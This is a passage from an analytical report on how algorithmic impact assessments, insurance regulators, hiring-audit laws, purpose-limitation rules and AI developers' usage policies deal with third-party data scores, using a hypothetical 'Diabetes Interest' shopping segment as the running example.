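If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15% from its risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. Higher levels bring stricter duties on matters such as outside review and human involvement in decisions. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of a system's design and again before launch, and they must publish the final result.

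The tool is for government, but we can try its scoring on the three private buyers. The points below are invented, and are the same for every buyer except in the two areas that deal most directly with how the buyer uses the product.

| Area | Maximum | Food advertiser | Life insurer | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project, system and algorithm | 54 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Data | 55 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
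| Decision | 8 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Impact | 52 | 4 | 30 | 36 |
| **Total** | **169** | **65 (38%)** | **96 (57%)** | **103 (61%)** |
| **Level** | | **II** | **III** | **III** |

This method separates the coupon from the job by only one level. The coupon would be at Level II even if it scored nothing for decision and impact, because the other areas contribute 60 points, or 36%. A hospital that used the same label to ration emergency care could add at most 60 points for decision and impact, for a total of 120, or 71%, which is still Level III. The real gap might be somewhat wider, since some project questions also cover the people affected. Even so, data questions carry more points than impact questions, so the tool is better at identifying risky data than at distinguishing trivial uses from serious ones.

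Because of the deduction, a single mitigation point can change the life insurer's level. With 62 points, its score falls from 96 to about 82, or 48%, which moves it down to Level II. With 61, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III.

Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose the life insurer doesn't know how the broker built the segment, and its data score drops from 33 to 13 as a result. Its total then falls to 76, or 45%, so not knowing moves it to Level II, which has lighter duties. The rule matters most for bought-in scores, because the buyer often can't see the seller's data or method. Giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage buyers to ask sellers for that information.

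Scores from different years aren't comparable either. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions worth 126 points. A raw score of 65 would have been 52%, enough for Level III, though a system might not earn the same points on both versions. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, reports that the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress.

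### A questionnaire for insurers

US insurance examiners start with the buyer. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, has been developing a set of optional forms for examining how insurers use AI. The set was first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and was later renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). NAIC's late-August draft (2026) has four parts.

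| Part | What the insurer reports |
|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems it uses in each operation, from marketing to claims, and how many models affect consumers directly or have a material effect on its finances |
| B | Who is responsible for AI, and how the insurer tests systems and oversees suppliers |
| C | Details of each high-risk model, including who built it, its limits, whether the insurer can change it and when it was last tested |
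| D | The types of data in its models, and which supplier each came from |

An examiner can stop after Part A if the insurer's use of AI looks limited or low-risk. The forms produce no overall score, so the examiner interprets the answers.

If a life insurer used the "Diabetes Interest" segment to choose whom to send an advertisement, the model would go in the marketing row of Part A and probably not count as having a direct consumer impact. It would count if the insurer used the segment to set premiums, which the definition expressly includes. The definition also covers claim denials, and the forms apply to motor insurers, so the forms cover two uses that the EU's list leaves out. They would not help a job applicant whom an ordinary employer rejected.

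Examiners might still miss the segment. Part D lists 25 types of data, including medical information, driving behaviour and characteristics used for targeted advertising, but it has no row for shopping records. An insurer might reasonably enter a label based on groceries under one of these types, or leave it out unless the examiner asked about shopping under "other". More seriously, in Part C the insurer sets its own criteria for which models are high-risk. Examiners can ask for its full list of models and its reasons, but they need to know which entry to question.

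### What the NAIC pilot found

Twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, began testing the forms in March 2026. Some included them in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as separate questionnaires. Insurers had objected before the pilot started. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* describes a joint letter in which their trade groups complained that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, had no set length and might lead to penalties.

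The pilot mostly revealed problems with the questions. By July, NAIC had identified several terms that needed tighter definitions, including "materiality". The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, reported that the term "material financial impact" had confused its members significantly. It also complained that the forms didn't make clear whether insurers should report on individual models or on the larger systems that contain them. An examiner can't usefully compare two insurers' counts if one has counted models and the other systems. The August draft defined these terms and included separate questions for models and systems.

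The council also wanted regulators to exclude transparent methods such as generalised linear models, and to drop Part D as burdensome. NAIC kept both in the August draft. It gave linear models their own columns and warned that they too can cause unfair discrimination. The council has a better case for letting insurers give several states the same answers, which would save work without hiding anything. The draft already lets regulators accept an insurer's answers to another state if those answers are still current.

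The August update described the pilot's progress but gave no figures on harmful models or unfair premiums, so it is evidence that states can use the forms but not that the forms protect customers. NAIC planned to consider a final version at its autumn meeting, which its *2026 Charges* (2026) lists for 16 November. Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has since proposed requiring ongoing tests of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Repeated tests could catch a change of use that a single questionnaire would miss.

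### Severity in human-rights assessments

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a company should put harm to people first and judge its severity by *scale* (how grave the harm is), *scope* (how many people it affects) and *irremediability* (how hard it would be to restore those people to their earlier position). A company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, or with those that would become irreversible if it waited.

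Under the Principles, a company should also try to prevent harms directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to them. A broker should therefore check how insurers and employers use the diabetes segment. If it has too many customers to check them all, it should start where the risk is greatest, with life insurers and recruiters before biscuit makers. The Principles are not legally binding in themselves, but some investors and companies use them.

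They contain no formula for combining the three parts of severity, and the choice of formula matters. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Use of the segment | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Sum | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a coupon | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Refusing life insurance | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Rejecting a job applicant | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

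Life insurance gets the highest rating for irremediability because, if the woman dies without cover, correcting her label won't provide for her family. Adding the ratings puts the coupon last. But an assessor who treats one very high rating as enough to make a harm severe would put the coupon above the lost job, because so many people receive coupons. Assessors have to judge whom to count before they can rate scope, and a sensible one would count only the people the coupon harms, such as those whose illness it reveals to a colleague. That would lower the coupon's scope rating.

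The methods differ most on the advertiser. Under the European criteria, both the advertiser and the employer must do an assessment. Canada's scoring puts the advertiser only one level below the employer, because all three buyers get the same points for the data and the system. The NAIC forms would cover the advertiser only if it were an insurer. Under a severity test, an assessor would give it little attention unless the label exposed someone. An assessor who wants to protect privacy will prefer the European answer, but one with time to examine only one buyer should choose by severity.

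### Do completed assessments work?

A good assessment should identify the serious risks, give a similar result whoever does it, and lead someone to change the system if necessary. There is little evidence on whether assessments do these things.

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari (2023) gave 38 university students roles such as product manager and had teams complete one of three existing impact assessment forms for an imagined generative AI system. Questionnaires before and after the exercise suggested that it could change students' views of the risks and of who was responsible for them. The students also doubted whether the forms could foresee or reduce harm. Because the systems were imaginary, the researchers couldn't compare the predicted harms with real ones.

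Real assessments have a similar limitation. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* include one for a machine-learning system that helps officials manage their work on claims. It scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, so the department did not have to get a peer review or notify the people affected. The score is based on what officials expected when they filled in the form. To learn whether Level I was right, someone would have to check whether claimants later received wrong or late decisions.

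Forms can also contain poor measures. In *Risky Analysis* (2023), the World Privacy Forum reviewed 18 AI governance tools from around the world and found that more than a third mentioned or recommended at least one faulty method. One fault was using the four-fifths rule outside the US employment setting it came from. The rule can miss a serious gap even when an assessor does the calculation correctly, as the examples of selective employers and insurance prices showed.

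There is little direct evidence on whether two assessors would give the same use the same grade. The confusion over terms in the NAIC pilot suggests that insurers, at least, would have filled in the early forms differently from one another. The best comparison comes from New York City, where two public bodies checked the same companies.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's law, enforced since 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race and ethnicity, using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, but might then face a discrimination claim.

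Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, who found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers that had posted neither did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, which is a serious defect in a law that relies on publicity.

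The city also found little non-compliance, identifying one case among the 32 companies it reviewed. When the state comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases. These are not proven violations, but the difference is too large for a few borderline judgements to explain.

For *Auditing Work*, Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. The law left key terms unclear, so sellers, employers and auditors defined them in practice. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and sellers. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common each problem is, but they help explain why the existence of an audit report is weak evidence that applicants are safe.

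### When the assessor sees the wrong use

New York's rules let several employers share an audit based on their combined data, as long as each one that has used the tool contributes its own. This saves money but can hide what an individual employer does. For example, a lenient employer and a selective one might each use the same score on 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
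|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 900 | 837 | 0.93 |
| Selective | 50 | 26 | 0.52 |
| Combined | 950 | 863 | 0.91 |

The combined ratio easily passes the four-fifths rule, although the selective employer selects women at about half the rate of men. The lenient employer makes most of the selections, so its results dominate the total. The auditor calculated the published ratio correctly, but it describes neither employer's decisions accurately and is badly wrong for the selective one.

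The problem is worse when an assessor has only the seller's description. A broker could truthfully report that it built the diabetes segment for food advertising, tested it for that use and found little risk. That assessment would be useless to someone whose life insurer had bought the segment. The Article 29 Working Party dealt with this by requiring each buyer to assess its own use, with help from the seller's assessment where appropriate. It gave the example of smart meters, whose manufacturer can inform an electricity company's assessment but can't do it for the company.

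Assessing the buyer helps only if the buyer describes its use accurately. At the NAIC meeting in August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, said that insurers typically tell him they don't use AI in underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. When he asks about controls, they most consistently answer that a human is involved. He learns most of this in conversation and has seen little documentation, which AM Best has no formal process for collecting. The insurers may be telling the truth, but an investor who relies on such answers can't tell whether the human reviewer ever changes a decision or just approves everything.

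Imsirovic suggested asking for evidence that controls work, such as a case in which a person challenged a result and changed it. An examiner could go further by starting from decisions instead of descriptions. She could pick 50 customers whose premiums rose and ask the insurer to trace every input that affected the price. If a segment affected one premium in ten, the chance that none of the 50 would show it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If it affected one in 200, the chance of missing it would be 78%, so she would need a much larger sample to find a rare use. This would take more work than a questionnaire, but it could reveal a shopping label the insurer had left off the form.

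## Can the seller of a score control what its buyers do?

A seller usually has to rely on what its buyers say they do with a score, whereas an examiner can demand an insurer's records. The seller's control also depends on what it delivers. If the seller of the "Diabetes Interest" segment keeps the model on its own computers, it sees every request and can cut a buyer off. Once it has sent out a column of labels or a copy of the model, it can't take either back.

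### Purpose limitation for data

Michèle Finck and Asia Biega's *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation* into two duties. A company must specify its purposes when it collects personal data, and it must not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that many enthusiasts for big data wanted to abolish the principle as outdated, but the EU kept it.

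A supermarket that records purchases to run a loyalty card could probably use the records to decide how many sugar-free biscuits to stock. Selling the records to a life insurer would be much harder to defend, because customers wouldn't expect it and it could cost them money. In *Purpose limitation and machine learning*, Funta and Kohlenz consider the problem particularly pronounced in sales, where companies hold purchase histories and loyalty-card records.

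The company itself judges whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, and it can skip that test if the person consents. Partly for these reasons, the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier call the principle of purpose limitation "rather toothless" in practice in a January 2024 preprint, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. They add that the principle becomes hard to enforce, or even to trace, once data has passed through many companies.

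### How a model leaves the purpose behind

Suppose 1,000 psychiatric patients let a hospital record their speech, and researchers use the recordings to fit this model:

log-odds of depression = 2*a* + *b* − 4,

where *a* is the speaker's average pause in seconds and *b* is 1 if the voice is flat and 0 if it isn't. Someone with a flat voice who pauses for 1.5 seconds gets a log-odds of 0, which means a 50% chance of depression. Someone with a lively voice who pauses for half a second gets −3, or about 5%. The finished model consists of three numbers: 2, 1 and −4. Nobody could work out from them who the patients were, but anyone who has them can score a stranger's voice.

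The GDPR covers only personal data, so it doesn't apply to those three numbers. Larger models are less clear-cut because they can memorise parts of their training data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's data-protection authorities, advised authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting personal data about the people in its training data, or obtaining it by querying the model, is insignificant.

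A 2025 presentation by the EDPB's secretariat calls this a high bar. It adds that if a model meets it, unlawful handling of the original data should not affect how the model operates later. A hospital could therefore collect the recordings unlawfully and still end up with a model that the GDPR doesn't cover.

The GDPR applies again when an insurer runs the model on a caller, because her voice and her score are personal data. But the purpose the patients agreed to doesn't protect her, because she wasn't one of them. The insurer would probably ask for her consent, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that applicants often have to consent or lose the application. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, so she might be able to challenge it later if she learned what the software had listened for.

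### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier built their proposal around a hospital model of this kind. In their invented example, patients volunteer anonymised records and recordings for research that could improve psychiatric diagnosis. The researchers then sell the model to an insurer, which applies it to calls to its hotline. The insurer may feed the result into a larger risk model, so that no diagnosis appears in the customer's file. A company that assesses job interviews could also buy the model. *AI models*, heise online's interview with Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, mentions a real company that offers employers software to recognise depressed applicants by their voices.

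The insurer could also obtain the anonymised recordings and train a model of its own. The proposal therefore has two rules:

- For models: anyone may train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the original holder collected the training data.
- For training data: anyone who wants to train a model on a dataset must prove why the original holder collected it, and must train and use the model in line with those purposes.

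Under the first rule, the hospital couldn't sell the model to the insurer, and the insurer couldn't use it even as part of a larger system. The second rule would stop the insurer from training its own version on the recordings. Both rules would apply to anonymous data, and they mainly protect people who were never in the dataset. A patient who volunteers a recording helps create a tool that works on everyone else, who had no say.

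The final AI Act already does part of this. A life insurer or employer that repurposed the hospital's model would probably take on the provider's duties under Article 25. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier wrote before the final text was public, but their main complaint still holds, because the provider's duties don't include showing that the new purpose matches the one the patients agreed to. The Act also bans software that infers emotions at work, though a seller could argue that depression is an illness, not an emotion.

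### Would the proposal work?

A purpose can be so broad that it limits very little. The preprint itself gives "medical care" as an example, and a private health insurer could argue that pricing cover is part of medical care. A broker could collect shopping data for "consumer insight" and then sell it to anyone.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest that the law could list allowed and forbidden purposes, and they would have a supervisory authority, not the seller alone, decide what a system's purpose is. The EU has such lists for its European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health data, and forbids using the data for insurance and credit contracts or for advertising. A list of forbidden uses would stop the sale to the insurer no matter how vaguely the hospital had described its research. Allowed purposes are harder to define, and Ruschemeier told heise online that those of the health data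 space are "very broad". Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also leave open whether a new purpose must match the original one or only be compatible with it.

A strict rule against using data for new purposes could block good uses as well as bad ones. The US hospital score that underestimated Black patients' needs was trained on insurance claims, which insurers collect to pay bills. Choosing patients for extra care is a different purpose, and so is retraining the model to reduce its racial bias. Financial companies told Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, that fixing purposes during development would limit their choice of uses and could discourage beneficial ones (*Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*). The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that promotes the use of data, urged the regulator to refine how it applies purpose limitation to generative models.

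Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that limits help research, because patients are more willing to volunteer if they trust that their data will stay in medicine. They cite press reports that UK Biobank, which holds volunteers' health data, shared anonymised data with insurance companies. The argument is plausible, but they give no figures on how many volunteers such reports put off. Nor does it help a hospital that later discovers a second good use for its model, because the hospital can't ask patients for permission again once it has removed their names. A workable version of the rule would need some authority that could approve a new purpose on those patients' behalf.

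Enforcement may be the biggest difficulty. Under the proposal, developers would trace where their data came from and assess what else a model could do. If the model could serve a high-risk use such as hiring, they would register it in a public database and wait for permission before publishing it openly. The authority could instead require *hosted access*, where users send requests to the developer's computers without receiving a copy of the model.

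Ruschemeier told heise online that models are easier to regulate than datasets because they need a certain infrastructure. This argument is stronger for large language models than for most scores. The depression model above, for example, is small enough to fit in a text message. Hosting the model wouldn't give the developer complete control either, since a buyer could submit 10,000 recordings, save the results and use them to train a copy, though the developer would at least have a record of the requests.

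### Checking who the buyer is

Sellers can also act without a new law, first by screening their customers. In 2005 ChoicePoint, which also made credit-based insurance scores, disclosed that criminals had opened accounts by posing as legitimate businesses. The FTC said the records of more than 163,000 people were compromised and at least 800 cases of identity theft followed. It alleged that ChoicePoint had missed obvious warning signs, such as applicants who gave commercial mail drops as business addresses. In 2006 the company paid a $10 million penalty and $5 million for victims. It also agreed to verify its customers, in some cases by visiting their premises, and to audit how they used consumer reports.

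Researchers at Duke University later found that some brokers still did little to check their buyers. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* (2023), Joanne Kim contacted 37 brokers, and 11 were willing and able to sell her data on people with conditions such as depression and anxiety. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, published the same year, Justin Sherman and colleagues bought named records on serving members of the US military for as little as 12 cents each, some of them through a website with an Asian domain name. Only some of the brokers asked for proof of identity.

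These studies are good evidence that a determined buyer can find a lax seller, but they are too small to show how common lax sellers are. A 2024 federal law has since barred brokers from selling sensitive data to buyers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but it does not restrict sales to domestic insurers.

Better identity checks wouldn't stop that insurer either, because it is a real company. The seller has to ask what the insurer wants the label for, and even if the marketing department answers honestly, the underwriters may find the label in the company's data a year later and start using it.

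### Contracts and separate products

A seller can ban some uses of a score by contract, but it has to discover a breach before it can act. Facebook's rules barred app developers from passing on users' data, yet one developer gave data on millions of people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2015 Facebook demanded that both delete the data and accepted their written assurances that they had. In 2018 journalists reported that copies had survived.

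The person being scored usually isn't a party to the contract and can't enforce it. In the Georgia case, Thomson Reuters' ban on using its records for hiring protected the company but not the applicant.

A seller can make contracts easier to keep by offering separate products for separate uses. An insurer could then buy a score trained and tested for insurance. But if that score costs £1 a name and the marketing label costs 5p, an insurer with 100,000 customers would save £95,000 by buying the label instead and using it for pricing. The price difference would give some buyers a reason to break their contracts.

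Withholding the labels from buyers is safer. If the seller delivers a food company's advertisements itself, the company never gets a list of people in the "Diabetes Interest" segment. The company could still identify the people who respond, but not the others in the segment.

### Logs, audits and refusals

If buyers look people up on the seller's system, the seller's logs can reveal a change of use. A company planning a mailing might look up 10,000 people at once every few months. If it starts looking them up one at a time, all day long, it may be using the label to answer requests for quotes. A buyer hiding the change could avoid this pattern by scoring all its customers at once and storing the results.

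Logs also help only if someone watches them. In 2008 ChoicePoint switched off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases and didn't notice for four months, according to the FTC. During that time an intruder searched the records of 13,750 people. ChoicePoint paid another $275,000 in 2009.

In an older method, sellers of mailing lists plant invented people in a list, at addresses they control, and check what mail arrives. This catches a company that mails the list more often than it has paid for. It wouldn't catch an insurer or employer that misuses the label, because an invented person never asks for a quote or applies for a job.

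Audits can find such uses if the seller chooses the right customers to audit. If a seller with 1,000 buyers audits 50 at random each year, any one buyer has a 77% chance of not being audited in five years (0.95⁵). If only 30 of the buyers are insurers or recruiters, the seller could audit all of them every year with less work. The seller would still miss an advertising agency that passed the labels to an insurer.

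Refusing a sale is the most reliable control, but only when the buyer cannot buy elsewhere. Facebook's refusal ended Admiral's plan, but brokers have many competitors. A buyer that asked five of the 37 brokers in Kim's study, chosen at random, would have had an 85% chance of finding at least one that would sell.

### AI developers' rules on hiring and insurance

A buyer may no longer need a broker's score. An employer can give a general-purpose language model a CV and ask for a score out of 100, and an insurer can give it a customer's shopping record and ask how likely the customer is to have diabetes. The model's developer then becomes the seller of a score it didn't design.

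OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is dated 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and insurance | No "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each recommendation and be able to change it |
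| Telling the person that AI was involved | No specific rule for these decisions | Required |
| Inferring sensitive traits, such as illness | Banned, along with profiling | No general ban, but users may not misuse private health data |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Include fixed rules and some favourable decisions, such as paying a claim |

Anthropic's policy mostly sets rules according to use. Its list of high-risk areas includes setting premiums and ranking applicants, but not choosing who gets a coupon. OpenAI also restricts the inference itself, so its ban seems to cover guessing which shoppers have diabetes, even if only to send them coupons. That protects people from having private information exposed as well as from bad decisions, but the wording is very broad. It prohibits evaluating people based on "personal traits", while another part of the policy allows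 AI in hiring if a person reviews the result. An employer scoring applicants for conscientiousness couldn't easily tell which part applied.

Anthropic's exceptions leave a different gap. If an insurer told Claude to add £300 to the premium of everyone labelled "Diabetes Interest", Claude would be applying a fixed rule without judging anyone. The review and disclosure requirements would apparently not apply, although the woman who shops for her diabetic father would pay the same £300. Internal summaries are also exempt if they aren't the final recommendation, so an employer could ask for summaries of 500 CVs and reject the people whose summaries looked weak.

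Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. An employer that used Claude internally to screen CVs could have argued that the requirements didn't cover it. The current policy closes this gap by applying to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, and its employment category expressly includes screening and ranking.

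Other developers have adopted similar rules. Google's December 2024 policy barred automated decisions that harm people's rights in areas such as employment and insurance unless a human supervises them. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4, a model that anyone can download, prohibited unlawful discrimination in employment and other essential services.

All these rules are hard to enforce. A developer that hosts its model can see an employer ask for 500 rankings, but not whether the recruiter spends a week checking them or approves them all in five minutes. Meta can't even see the request if the employer runs Llama on its own computer. OpenAI and Anthropic monitor use and can cut off customers that break the rules, but neither reports in its policies how often it has done so over hiring or insurance. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for how it uses the output.

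### Supervising insurers' suppliers

US insurance regulators are trying to reach sellers through the insurers that buy from them. NAIC's *12/9/25 Exposure Draft* (2025) proposed oversight of outside companies whose data or models insurers use in ways that directly affect consumers. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* described required registration with state insurance departments as a key part of the plan. The law firm's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the regulators were considering industry comments that might narrow it.

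The 8 July version of NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) made registration voluntary and limited the first phase to pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes motor and home cover. A seller that registered would describe how it checks its data and models, name the insurers that had bought them and report important changes. Every year, one of its senior leaders would have to attest that the products complied with insurance law in each state where insurers used them. That leader could not honestly sign without finding out how the insurers used the products, so the attestation could push sellers to ask.

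The strongest part of the draft lets a regulator bar insurers in its state from using a product if the supplier refuses to provide information the regulator requests. This power doesn't depend on registration. It gives the regulator leverage over a company it doesn't license, because the supplier could lose all its property and casualty insurance customers in the state at once.

The draft would cover a motor insurer that used the "Diabetes Interest" segment in its pricing model. The draft defines pricing data by how the insurer uses it, so a broker that sold the segment for targeting coupons could become a supplier of pricing data without knowing it. That broker would have no reason to register, and the regulator would have to learn of the segment from the insurer. The draft's first phase covers motor but not life insurance, the reverse of the EU's high-risk list.

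The plan was still a draft in July, and much of it depends on the states. Some states can review only an insurer's rates and can't approve a supplier's model separately, and some may need new laws to keep suppliers' trade secrets confidential. NAIC would keep the registry's contents confidential, so a driver couldn't use it to find out who had sold data about her. Suppliers should, however, explain how people can see and correct their records. Insurers would remain fully responsible for their premiums, even if a supplier had made attestations about its product.
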